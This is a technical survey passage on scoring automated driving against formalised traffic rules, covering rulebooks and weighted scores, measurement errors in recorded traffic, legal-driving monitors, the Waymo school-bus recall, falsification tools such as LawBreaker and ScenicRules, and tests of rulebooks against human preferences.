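In the van episode from the first section, suppose a planner must choose between two plans at second 2, when the car is travelling at 8 m/s, 16 m behind the van. One plan goes round the van, as in the trace, and covers 28 m in 4 s. The other brakes, stops after 14 m and waits. The reference planner also covers 28 m. Nobody is coming the other way, and both plans do equally well on everything except road position and distance covered.

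| | Go round | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Over the centre line | up to 0.8 m | never |
| More than 0.5 m off centre for more than 2 s | yes | no |
| Ego progress | 1 | 0.5 |
| Default rulebook of Chang and colleagues | worse | better |
| EPDMS, if DDC is 1 for both | 14/16 = 0.875 | 13.5/16 = 0.844 |

Under the rulebook, waiting wins on road compliance, because the default version of that rule requires the whole car to be on the correct side. Progress is never compared, so waiting would win even if the car had to cross the line by only a centimetre, however long the van stayed. Under EPDMS, going round wins because waiting loses 0.5 of the progress score, while a lane-keeping failure lowers the total only as much as losing 0.4 would. If the van were 3 m further away, the waiting car could cover 17 m and would narrowly win with a score of 0.877. It seems odd that such a small change in distance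 reverses the verdict.

The EPDMS result also depends on three things that have little to do with the quality of the drive. The table assumes that the driving-direction check uses the car's centre, which never crosses the line. If the check also counted the overhang, the car would cover 7 m in an oncoming lane within a second, and going round would score 0. If the human driver in the recording went round the van and failed the same checks, the filter would raise the score for going round to 1. If the reference planner waited behind the van, its distance would be 14 m, so waiting would get full marks for progress and a total of 1, against 0.875 for going round.

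The rulebook's verdict is more stable, but most drivers would probably call it wrong. Ranking progress above road compliance would favour going round the van, but it would also favour crossing the line on a clear road to get one metre further. Censi and colleagues' obstacle example avoids this by splitting progress into two rules. A yes-or-no rule at the top covers whether the car is blocked, and a rule at the bottom covers path length. Going round the van then ranks above waiting behind it, but crossing the line on a clear road still ranks below staying in the lane. The evaluator still has to define when a van blocks the lane, since a driver who has stopped to let somebody out may be about to move off.

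## Scoring recorded driving

Rulebooks and weighted scores both rely on the result for each rule being correct. On a recorded drive, that result depends on a series of measurements and calculations, and a small early error can change it.

### From video to verdict

Many public recordings of traffic come from drones that hover above a road. Suppose one films two cars driving at 30 m/s on a motorway, neither breaking a rule. The first is in the right-hand lane, with its left side 10 cm inside the lane line. The second is in the lane to its left, 8 m ahead.

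Software draws a box around each vehicle in every video frame and links each vehicle's boxes over time into a *track*. A map supplies the lane boundaries, speed limits and signs. A track might place a car 20 cm too far to the left.

The monitor next assigns the vehicles to lanes. Under the interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, a vehicle occupies every lane that its outline touches. The car seems to be 10 cm over the line, so the monitor assigns it to both lanes.

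The monitor then computes the predicates. "In the same lane" becomes true for the two cars because they share the left-hand lane. For the safe distance, the rule set assumes that the front car can brake at 10.5 m/s², and that the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 s:

0.3 · 30 + 30² / (2 · 10) − 30² / (2 · 10.5) = 11.1 m

The gap is only 8 m, so "safe distance" is false. The formula requires a safe distance to every vehicle ahead in the same lane that has not just cut in, so the monitor records a violation for following too closely. A 20 cm sideways error has caused the car to fail a rule about following distance. If the car had really been 10 cm over the line, a 20 cm error to the right would have hidden the violation. A misplaced lane line on the map has the same effect on every vehicle driving close to it, and can change the violation rate of a whole recording.

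Gaps in a track also affect the score. The German rules give a driver three seconds to restore the safe distance after another vehicle cuts in. If the recording starts one second after the cut-in began, or if the tracker loses the other vehicle and gives it a new identity, the record does not contain the start of the cut-in, so the driver does not get the three seconds.

Position errors also cause speed errors. If the recorded position jumps 20 cm between two samples a tenth of a second apart, a stationary car appears to move at 2 m/s. Unless the software smooths the track, that is enough to interrupt the three-second standstill that the stop-sign formula requires. Missing information can also cause false violations. The stop-sign rule applies only where there is no working traffic light, so if the map omits the light, a driver who passes the sign on green is recorded as violating the rule.

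Evaluating the formula itself adds almost no error. Esterle and colleagues use a program called Spot to turn each formula into an automaton, which moves from one state to the next as it reads the predicates at each time step. But the formula can magnify errors in its inputs, since a single false sample is enough to break an "always" rule. If a predicate is wrong in one sample in a thousand, independently of the others, about 22% of lawful drivers would get a violation in a track of 250 samples, which is ten seconds of video at 25 frames per second. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the share would probably be lower. A tolerance also helps:

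G( F[0 s, 0.5 s] (safe distance) )

This requires a safe distance at some point in every half second. It ignores shorter lapses, including real ones.

The last step is to report the violations, and the result depends on whether they are measured as a share of time or a share of vehicles. A car that is too close for one second of a twelve-second track breaks the rule 8% of the time, but in the share of vehicles it counts the same as a car that is too close for the whole track.

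### Human drivers under the German rules

Three studies have checked public recordings of human drivers against German rule sets. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their interstate rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways that tracks each vehicle for several seconds. They tested their intersection rules on more than 2,000 road users, some simulated and the rest recorded at two intersections with priority signs in inD, a similar collection. Esterle and colleagues used one German and one Chinese merge from the INTERACTION dataset, and they report percentages but not the number of vehicles.

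| Rule | Recording | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | highD | 37.1% of vehicles |
| Speed limit | highD | 22.1% of vehicles |
| No unnecessary braking | highD | 5.1% of vehicles |
| No passing on the right | highD | 0.8% of vehicles |
| Not impeding traffic | highD | 0.2% of vehicles |
| Any of the interstate rules | highD | 63.4% of vehicles |
| Stop sign | inD | about 10% of vehicles |
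| Zipper merge | INTERACTION | about 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
| Safe distance | INTERACTION | about 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Safe lane change | INTERACTION | about a quarter of lane changes in both countries |

The shares of vehicles that broke each interstate rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. If speeding and violations of the safe distance were independent, about 8% of vehicles would have done both. The overlap may be smaller because a driver stuck behind another vehicle has little chance to speed.

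The stop-sign figure understates how often drivers broke the rule, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed the stop sign and so could not break it. If a quarter of them did pass it, for example, 40% of those drivers broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues found that the violators mostly rolled through slowly, while some stopped on the line or just past it. Almost all vehicles gave way when they had to.

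The differences between Germany and China are hard to interpret. Esterle and colleagues applied German rules to Chinese drivers, who are not subject to them, and the two merges had different layouts and traffic. For example, drivers at the Chinese merge were much more likely to overtake with a speed advantage below 10 km/h, a threshold that came from a German court.

### What a high violation rate means

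A high violation rate can mean that many drivers broke the law, that the formula is stricter than the law, or that the data are bad. On German motorways, 37% of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule, and all three causes could have contributed.

The constants suggest that many of these drivers really were too close. At 30 m/s, a gap of 11.1 m is a time gap of less than 0.4 s. If the reaction time were 1 s, as Esterle and colleagues assume, the safe distance would be 32.1 m, and the violation rate could only be higher.

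However, the formula can also count ordinary overtaking as a violation. A car doing 36 m/s (130 km/h) behind a truck doing 24 m/s needs a gap of 48 m under the same constants. A driver who moves out to pass when the truck is 40 m away breaks the rule, and one such moment is enough to classify the vehicle as a violator. Under the statute, drivers "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance", which allows exceptions that the formula does not. Position errors near lane lines could also add violations, as in the example above.

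The speed limit has a similar problem. The formula counts any excess as a violation, so a truck at 81 km/h under the 80 km/h limit for trucks counts the same as one at 100. For vehicles driving close to the limit, a small speed measurement error can determine whether they are counted as breaking it.

An evaluator can often tell the explanations apart from the size and location of the violations. If a tolerance of 3 km/h removes most speeding violations, measurement error or minor speeding is a more likely explanation than reckless driving. If most violators are in one lane, the map may be wrong. Watching a sample of the violations on video would also help. None of the three studies reports such a breakdown, and Esterle and colleagues leave the search for false alarms and missed violations to future work. The violation rates in the three studies are therefore better evidence about the formulas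 than about how lawfully people drive.

### Monitoring a vehicle as it drives

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, derived thresholds from human driving to try to avoid making them too strict. They encoded six articles of Chinese traffic law, four for motorways and two for intersections, in metric temporal logic. Each formula consists of a trigger and a judgement. For example, the rule against driving on lane lines is triggered only when the vehicle's outline overlaps a line. Complex manoeuvres reuse the triggers of simpler ones, so the monitor evaluates only the articles that are currently relevant.

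Some of the articles contain exact numbers, but others only forbid drivers to "impede" or "interfere" with other road users. Yu and colleagues set thresholds for these terms on the principles that there should be no crash and that the other driver should not have to change behaviour. They counted drivers as disturbed if they braked at more than 0.7 m/s² or left the usual range of positions within the lane.

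The data come from two collections of drone recordings. AD4CHE has 53,761 tracks from four congested Chinese motorways, and SIND has 30,953 from intersections in four Chinese cities. The last column of the table gives the share of vehicles that broke each rule, out of those it applied to.

| Duty | What triggers a warning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed | outside the posted limits or, without a sign, outside 100–120 km/h in the left of two lanes | 95.1% |
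| Following distance | 50 m or less, at speeds below 100 km/h | 84.5% |
| Not driving on lane lines | overlapping a line for more than 6 s | 4.0% |
| Not impeding others when changing lane | time to collision with the vehicle ahead of 1.8 s or less, or too short a gap behind | 19.3% |
| Traffic lights | being on the stop line or crossing it at red, or at yellow if the vehicle reached it too late | 9.9% |
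| Not interfering when turning left | arriving within 3.4 s of an oncoming vehicle at the point where their paths cross | 1.8% |

The first two rates are so high because the roads were congested. One car that broke both rules was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the vehicle in front. The formulas follow the text of the law closely, but they have no exception for traffic jams, in which drivers cannot reach 100 km/h and nobody would leave a 50 m gap. The drivers were not reckless, and the data were probably fine.

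Yu and colleagues chose a 6-second threshold for lane lines because 99% of complete lane changes in AD4CHE took no longer, and then used it to count violations in the same recordings. The resulting rate therefore mostly reflects where they set the threshold. The threshold also makes the formula more lenient than the law, since the article simply forbids driving on the line.

The required gap to the vehicle behind, in metres, is

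13.6 − 3.4 Δv

where Δv is the speed of the vehicle changing lane minus that of the vehicle behind, in m/s. The result cannot go below 0 or above 50 m. At equal speeds the required gap is 13.6 m, and if the vehicle changing lane is 5 m/s slower, it is 30.6 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would be much stricter. With the constants that Yu and colleagues use for it, two vehicles at 15 m/s would need about 52 m. Most drivers in the recordings left less than RSS requires, often without any visible reaction from the driver behind.

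Yu and colleagues set this threshold by analysing 767 lane changes, in 33 of which the driver behind was clearly disturbed. The threshold wrongly flags 160 compliant lane changes and misses 8 violations. Its false-positive rate of 24% is surprisingly high, given that they want few false alarms in a system for government use. It is also higher than the 18.9% of lane changes in the full dataset that the monitor flagged for too short a gap behind. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the full dataset covers a wider range of lane changes, but entirely lawful drivers might have produced a similar share of flags. The threshold for left turns produces fewer false alarms (9) than missed violations (42).

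A 20 cm position error can make the lane-line rule report a false violation or miss a real one. If a car stays 10 cm inside the line for 10 s but its recorded track is shifted 20 cm toward the line throughout, the monitor wrongly reports a violation after 6 s. If a car overlaps the line by 10 cm for 8 s but one sample in the middle is shifted 20 cm away from it, the timer presumably restarts and the monitor misses the violation. Traffic-light verdicts are also sensitive to position error, because about two-fifths of those violations involved vehicles on the stop line rather than past it.

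Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in one self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations at a test site in Shandong. The monitor detected all three, with a computation time of about 1.3 ms. In the first, the vehicle closed in on a slower one, and the monitor gave a warning when the gap fell to 50 m. In the second, the vehicle cut in front of another. In the third, it drove along a lane line, and the monitor gave a warning after 6 s. The tests show that the monitor works in real time, but three staged violations cannot show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

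The monitor evaluates only what has already happened, so its warnings come too late to prevent a violation. It also gets its data from the driving system it checks, so any vehicle that system fails to detect is also missing from the monitor's data.

### Robotaxis passing stopped school buses

The dependence on the vehicle's own perception matters for a recent case involving school buses in the United States. Drivers there must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a sign that folds out from the side) is extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covers an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also asked Waymo about a letter that listed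 19 such incidents that broke Texas and Austin law.

In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A new release had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A robotaxi that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. In rulebook terms, the software wrongly ranked clearing the way for the bus above stopping for it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

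A monitor could check for this with the formula

G( starts to pass → ¬(school bus stopped ∧ signals on) )

where "starts to pass" is true at the moment the car's front bumper draws level with the bus. The car's own position is easy to record. The monitor would also need the position and speed of the bus, the fact that it is a school bus, and the state of its lights and stop arm. It would need a map showing whether the road is divided, since many states let oncoming traffic continue in that case. A flashing light is dark in some samples, so "signals on" should look back over a short period:

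signals on = O[0 s, 1 s] (red light lit ∨ stop arm out)

Without this, a car might comply just because the light was dark when the car reached the bus. The drawback is that the rule stays active up to a second too long.

The robotaxi's own data would probably have been enough to detect the fault that led to the recall, because the software had recognised the bus and was yielding to it. Waymo identified the first known case, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring and without a citation. The car had slowed to 5 mph and then driven on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

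The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later incident that would have been harder to detect. On 12 January 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A monitor that took that answer as the value of "signals on" would have reported that the car complied. To catch the violation, it would have needed an independent source, such as the cameras on the bus's stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a high violation rate at that spot would have reflected unlawful driving rather than a faulty formula.

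In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to witness or film the violation, so a count from a monitor with reliable data on the buses' signals would be stronger evidence.

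## Scoring simulated driving and searching for violations

The fault in Waymo's software became apparent only after its cars had passed real school buses. In a simulator, an evaluator can present the software with a school bus and repeat the encounter at other speeds and distances. A simulated drive produces a trace, as a real drive does, and the simulator records every road user's exact position, which eliminates most of the measurement errors in recorded traffic. The evaluator still has to decide which situations to simulate.

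### Falsification as a loop

*Falsification* is an automated search for scenario settings in which the system under test breaks a specification. A program picks the settings, such as the gap to the car ahead and how hard that car brakes. The simulator runs the drive, with the system under test controlling the ego vehicle, and a monitor computes a score from the trace. The program then uses the score to pick settings for the next run.

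Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, both at 15 m/s. The car ahead brakes to a standstill, and the ego vehicle reacts after 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s². The rule is that the two cars never touch. The rule's robustness is the smallest gap between them or, if they collide, minus the extra distance the ego vehicle would have needed to avoid the collision. The search can vary the initial gap from 20 to 60 m and the braking of the car ahead from 5 to 9 m/s².

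| Sample | Initial gap (m) | Braking of car ahead (m/s²) | Rule kept? | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | yes | 35.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | yes | 26.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | yes | 6.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | yes | 1.6 |
| 5 | 22 | 8 | no | −1.4 |

If each sample gets only a yes or no, the first four get the same result, and the program has no basis for choosing which direction to search. The robustness shows that harder braking and a smaller gap both bring the cars closer to a collision, so the program can keep searching in that direction.

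Random sampling would also work here, since about 4.5% of the combinations of settings lead to a collision. But if a collision also required three other settings to each fall within a particular tenth of their range, only about 1 in 22,000 random samples would produce one. Guided search therefore helps most when a scenario has many settings.

A graded score doesn't always help. Predicates such as "the light is red" have no useful margin, so the score stays constant until the light changes. A search that only looks for the lowest score may also find the same violation repeatedly.

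### LawBreaker

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) addressed the second problem in *LawBreaker* by searching for different ways to break Chinese traffic law. They tested two versions of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator.

The specification language is a form of STL with predicates written from the driver's point of view, such as "traffic light ahead" or "pedestrian with priority ahead". An earlier language required the user to name each traffic light on the map, so every scenario needed its own formula. With the driver-based predicates, one formula works on any map.

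Sun and colleagues counted 60 rules in the regulations that constrain a vehicle's behaviour, as some articles contain several, and could express 57 of them in their language. One exception was the duty to obey ferry staff's instructions. They counted only 24 laws as testable in the simulator, mostly because the maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow lights. None of the 24 was for motorways.

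Article 38 covers traffic lights. In simplified notation, with speeds in km/h and intervals in time steps, the part about yellow lights is

G( (yellow ∧ at or past the line) → F[0, 2] (speed > 0.5) )

G( (yellow ∧ line within 3.5 m ∧ not yet at it) → F[0, 3] (speed < 0.5) )

A car that hesitates on the line breaks the first formula, and one that rushes the light breaks the second. LawBreaker derives a list of such violations for each law, with 82 in total for the testable laws. For each violation it has not yet found, it keeps the simulated drive that came closest. It then creates new tests by combining and slightly changing those drives' settings, including positions, speeds, weather and vehicle types. Testing with many automatically varied inputs is called *fuzzing*.

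Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, counting each clause separately, and those 14 clauses belong to eight articles. Apollo drove too fast in heavy rain and fog, misjudged its distance when overtaking a turning bus, and hesitated at a yellow light until it crossed on red. Accidents also occurred in 173 test cases, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with the newer Apollo 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's use of deep learning, which made it drive more aggressively.

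Some of these violations break only the formula, not the law. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires them to move. An Apollo car that stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a green light therefore counted as breaking the law, although Sun and colleagues themselves classify such cases as inefficiency. The accident count includes any drive with both an accident and a violation, which doesn't establish that one caused the other or that Apollo was at fault.

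A search also can't find violations that the formula misses. LawBreaker found no violation of the rule on priority at junctions without lights, which is

G( (no light ∧ junction within 0.5 m) → F[0, 2] ( (speed < 0.5) U ¬priority vehicle ahead ) )

This formula has the same weakness as the British stop-sign formula, because a single moment in the interval with no priority vehicle ahead makes it true. A car that cuts in front of a priority vehicle and is past it within two time steps satisfies the formula, so this result is weak evidence that Apollo gave way properly.

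Sun and colleagues compared their search with random sampling, using four runs in each setup and 420 tests per run. The table shows how many of the 82 ways to violate the laws each method found on average.

| Scenario | Driving system | Guided search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with lights | Apollo 6.0 | 25 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow and stationary vehicles | Apollo 6.0 | 25 | 20.25 |
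| Intersection with lights | Apollo 6.0 | 23.5 | 18.75 |
| T-junction with lights | Apollo 5.0 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow and stationary vehicles | Apollo 5.0 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
| Intersection with lights | Apollo 5.0 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

The guided search did better in every case, but by less than one violation in the last. Apollo broke many rules so easily that random tests found the violations too. The advantage would probably be larger for a better driving system, whose violations are rarer.

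### Later searches

Later work has mostly changed what guides the search. *BehAVExplor* (2023) rewards tests that make the ego vehicle behave in new ways. In 12 hours per scenario, it found an average of 5.6 to 9.4 distinct violations, 8% to 38% more than earlier methods. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tries to learn how scenes, actions and violations depend on one another, and uses this to decide which settings to change.

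*Natural Adversaries* (2024) reuses LawBreaker's formulas but varies only the placement of roadside objects, within road design guidelines. Apollo still broke every law it had broken in LawBreaker's tests. This is worrying because such scenes could easily occur on a real street, whereas LawBreaker could generate unrealistic ones, such as a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

In October 2026, *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* added language models that translate the laws. It still tests Apollo 7.0, a release several years old, in LGSVL. This makes search methods easier to compare, but the violations found may not be representative of vehicles now on the road.

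### The scenarios and results of ScenicRules

The benchmark by Chang and colleagues combines falsification with a rulebook. They write scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a parameter can be a range instead of a single number. In one of their programs, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection at 6 to 11 m/s while a pedestrian crosses 5 to 15 m ahead at 1 to 3 m/s.

Even three other road users can be combined in over a million ways, so Chang and colleagues needed a small selection of scenarios that represents the rest. They described each scenario by a short list of attributes, such as "ego vehicle turns right" and "the other car is ahead and goes straight". The distance between two scenarios is the number of attributes in which they differ. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the scenario furthest from all those already chosen.

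They selected 100 of the 1,616 possible scenarios with two other vehicles and 100 of the 3,232 that also include a pedestrian. Every omitted scenario differs from at least one selected scenario in no more than two attributes. Scenarios in the first group have only five attributes, so changing two can make a large difference, such as turning left across oncoming traffic instead of driving straight on. The selection also favours variety over frequency, so a rare combination is as likely to be included as a common one.

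Another 27 scenarios come from reports of autonomous-vehicle collisions in California. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program, and a person usually made minor corrections.

Chang and colleagues tested two planners. The rule-based one follows a given path, using a standard controller to correct deviations. The learned one is a policy included with the MetaDrive simulator and trained there by trial and error. For each scenario, the search tried 30 settings, balancing untried settings against settings similar to those that had already produced violations. The error value, which weights broken rules by priority, is rescaled here so that 0 means no rules were broken and 1 means all were.

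| Scenarios | Planner | Samples with a broken rule | Average error value | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | learned | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with VRUs | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Common, with VRUs | learned | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
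| Near-accident, vehicles only | learned | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with VRUs | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with VRUs | learned | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

### What it means to break at least one rule

Rates of 76.6% to 99.3% are less alarming than they sound, because a sample counts whether the car hit a pedestrian or drifted slightly off centre. Chang and colleagues also report that the rule-based planner broke 92.9% of the rules at least once in scenarios without VRUs and 94.7% in scenarios with them. These figures match 13 of 14 rules and 18 of 19, so the evaluation evidently included lane centring and all three comfort rules.

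The lane-centring rule adds up the car's distance from the centre line over the whole drive. If the rules are taken literally, a car breaks this one if it is ever a centimetre off centre, and breaks a comfort rule if it ever speeds up. Some samples broke no rule, so the software presumably allows a tolerance, and the violation rates depend on its size.

Some violations are unavoidable, even for a perfect driver, because some scenarios require the ego vehicle to change lanes and a car breaks the lane-keeping rule whenever any part of it is outside its current lane. Chang and colleagues did not test human drivers on these scenarios, but most of the vehicles recorded on German motorways broke at least one interstate rule, even though nobody had searched for situations that would make them do so.

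The planners are also much simpler than the software in a robotaxi. In one printed program, the ego vehicle follows its lane at a fixed speed and brakes when something in the lane comes within a set distance, between 6 and 10 m. At 11 m/s it would need 7.6 m to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s², so it would hit a stationary car if the set distance were shorter than that. Chang and colleagues leave more advanced systems to future work.

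The average error value is more informative than the share of samples with a broken rule. In near-accident scenarios with vehicles only, the two planners have almost the same share, but the rule-based planner's error value is nearly twice as high. In common scenarios, the rule-based planner has the lower error value. The combinations of broken rules also help with diagnosis. In one scenario, an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path. With some settings the ego vehicle hits the car, and with others it swerves off the drivable area. A developer would need to fix these failures in different ways.

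### Generating dangerous scenarios from formulas

The searches described so far look for a scenario that breaks a formula about good driving. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (November 2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues instead write an STL formula that describes the dangerous scenario. A program then changes an ordinary traffic scene as little as possible until it satisfies the formula.

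In their braking scenario, the car ahead is the attacker. Its main clause is roughly

F[0.8 s, 2 s] G[0 s, 1 s] (attacker's acceleration < −3.5 m/s²) ∧ F[2.4 s, 5 s] (contact with ego vehicle)

The contact is with an ego vehicle that does not react. A second set of clauses requires that an ego vehicle that does react avoids the collision. The reacting vehicle may respond no earlier than 0.6 s after the attacker's braking becomes observable. The program computes this response with access to the attacker's later motion, so Zeng and colleagues also checked whether simple braking would have been enough to avoid the collision.

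Each clause belongs to one vehicle, and the program may change only that vehicle's motion to satisfy it. Without this restriction, the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe is to move the attacker away, which removes the danger. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the restriction, the share of valid scenarios in 400 test cases fell from 71% to 1%. A conventional method, which adds up hand-weighted objectives, reached 57%. To count as valid, a scenario had to pass separate checks, which share no code with the formulas, for a real threat, a way for the ego vehicle to avoid it and plausible behaviour by the attacker.

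Language models can draft the formulas from a description, and a checker returns errors for them to fix. For instance, it rejects a clause that lets the ego vehicle respond before the attack is observable. Six models produced valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts, compared with 100 when they wrote the objective as program code. However, the advantage was only 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −8 to 14, in the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had fixed in advance on a subset of the descriptions. The most common problem was a formula that the program could not satisfy in the given traffic scene, such as one that required a turning car to stay on the ego vehicle's road.

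Two learned planners caused a collision or left the road in 6% to 18% of the generated scenarios, compared with 0% to 4% of the original scenes. These failures are more meaningful than LawBreaker's accidents because the collisions were avoidable. In all 284 valid scenarios from the main comparison, just braking in lane at 2 m/s² or less would have avoided a collision.

But the failure rate also depends on a constant in the formula. Zeng and colleagues added a requirement that, by the time the ego vehicle may respond, it already needs to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the attacker. In braking scenarios on CommonRoad, this raised one planner's failure rate from 14% to 57% and the other's from 9% to 28%, although neither planner had changed.

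### What the simulator leaves out

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) place simulation between formal proof, which covers every case but rests on assumptions, and road tests, which are realistic but cover few cases. They warn that in an inaccurate simulator, a system can appear to satisfy a rule it would break in reality, so developers have to check simulated behaviour against physical tests.

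Simulated road users often don't react to the ego vehicle. In the ScenicRules programs, the other cars follow their paths at a set speed, and in the scenarios of Zeng and colleagues everyone except the attacker and the ego vehicle keeps to a fixed path. If the ego vehicle brakes for a pedestrian, a scripted car behind may drive into it, and the collision counts against the ego vehicle. Such a simulation can also miss violations. Rules against hindering others usually depend on whether another driver had to brake, and a scripted car never brakes for the ego vehicle, so an evaluator can't check those rules this way. *DynNPC* (2024) generates the behaviour of other road users dynamically to find more violations that the driving system itself causes.

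Simulated tests may also bypass the driving system's perception. Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the true positions of all road users because its perception software was still under development, so their tests could not have revealed errors such as mistaking a school bus for a lorry. Delays between the simulator and the driving system can also create violations that would not happen on the road. Sun and colleagues repeated each violation at least three times, but acknowledge that the simulator may still have caused some of them.

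Comfort scores depend heavily on how the simulator models a vehicle. Zeng and colleagues use a model that limits acceleration but not jerk, so a car can go from a steady speed to braking at 4.5 m/s² within one step of 0.1 s. That is a jerk of 45 m/s³, over ten times NAVSIM's limit for longitudinal jerk. They don't score comfort, so this doesn't affect their results, but anyone who applied a comfort formula to these traces would partly be measuring the vehicle model. A simulator with perfectly smooth roads understates discomfort because it leaves out vibration that passengers would feel.

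### From violations per scenario to risk per kilometre

A search for violations deliberately picks situations in which the system does badly, so its violation rate does not estimate how often the system would break rules on the road. To estimate risk per kilometre, an evaluator would also need to know how often each scenario occurs and how its settings are distributed in real traffic:

violations per km = Σ (occurrences of scenario per km × probability of a violation when it occurs)

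Suppose a search produces collisions in 30% of its samples for sudden braking and in 5% for cut-ins. On the road, sudden braking might occur once every 50,000 km and lead to a collision 2% of the time, which is one collision every 2.5 million km. Cut-ins might occur once every 100 km and lead to a collision 0.1% of the time, which is one collision every 100,000 km. Cut-ins would then cause 25 times as many collisions as sudden braking, although they looked safer in the search.

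Zeng and colleagues take a small step towards weighting results by frequency. They generated at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 37 crash types defined by NHTSA, and these 11 account for 46.9% of crashes. But this percentage measures coverage of crashes caused mostly by human drivers, and autonomous vehicles may fail in different situations. The ScenicRules results are not weighted by frequency.

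If the program records how likely it was to pick each setting, the evaluator can partly correct for how the search selects settings. The evaluator weights each violation by how likely its settings are on the road, divided by how likely the search was to pick them. This is straightforward for random sampling, but much harder for a search like LawBreaker's, which generates each test from earlier ones. It also requires data on how often other drivers brake hard or cut in closely, and recordings contain the fewest examples of the most dangerous settings.

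## How well prioritised rules match human preferences

The value of a search for violations depends on the rules it uses, and a rulebook's verdicts depend on the priorities chosen for its rules. Researchers can test both the rules and the priorities by showing people two drives, asking which was better and comparing their answers with the rulebook's. They have tested two rulebooks this way, using the same collection of human judgements for both.

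### The Reasonable Crowd study

Helou, Dusi and colleagues built this collection at Motional for *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They created 92 traffic scenarios and simulated several ways of driving through each, 576 drives in all. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% of drives broke none, but the researchers did not intend them as examples of safe driving.

Annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable drive. They needed a good record on the site and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and had to pass a test with easy pairs. Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 judgements, about 24 per pair.

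To get a single answer for each pair, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which fits a score s to every drive so that

P(x preferred to y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y))

The drive with the higher score counts as the better one. Since a drive's score depends on all of its comparisons, the higher-scoring drive in a close pair can differ from the one the majority chose.

Experts wrote the rulebook without seeing the data. The most important of its 14 rules covers collisions with vulnerable road users, and the second covers collisions with vehicles. The rest cover the drivable area, clearance, yielding, the correct side of the road, speed and lane keeping. The rulebook compares two drives by the most important rule each one breaks or, if that is the same rule, by how badly each breaks it. It could not compare 118 of the pairs. In most of these, the most important violations were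 of left and right clearance, which the rulebook does not rank against each other.

On the remaining 1,564 pairs, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues also let a small decision tree, trained on the data, settle the pairs that the rulebook could not compare, which gave 78.4% over all pairs. They compared this with models that learned entirely from the data, using the differences between the two drives' violation scores:

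| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 76.4% |
| Rulebook, with decision tree for incomparable pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The figures for the four methods are uncertain by 2 to 4 percentage points, so the rulebook and logistic regression did about equally well. This is a good result for the rulebook, because it was not fitted to the data, while logistic regression was trained on other scenarios from the same dataset.

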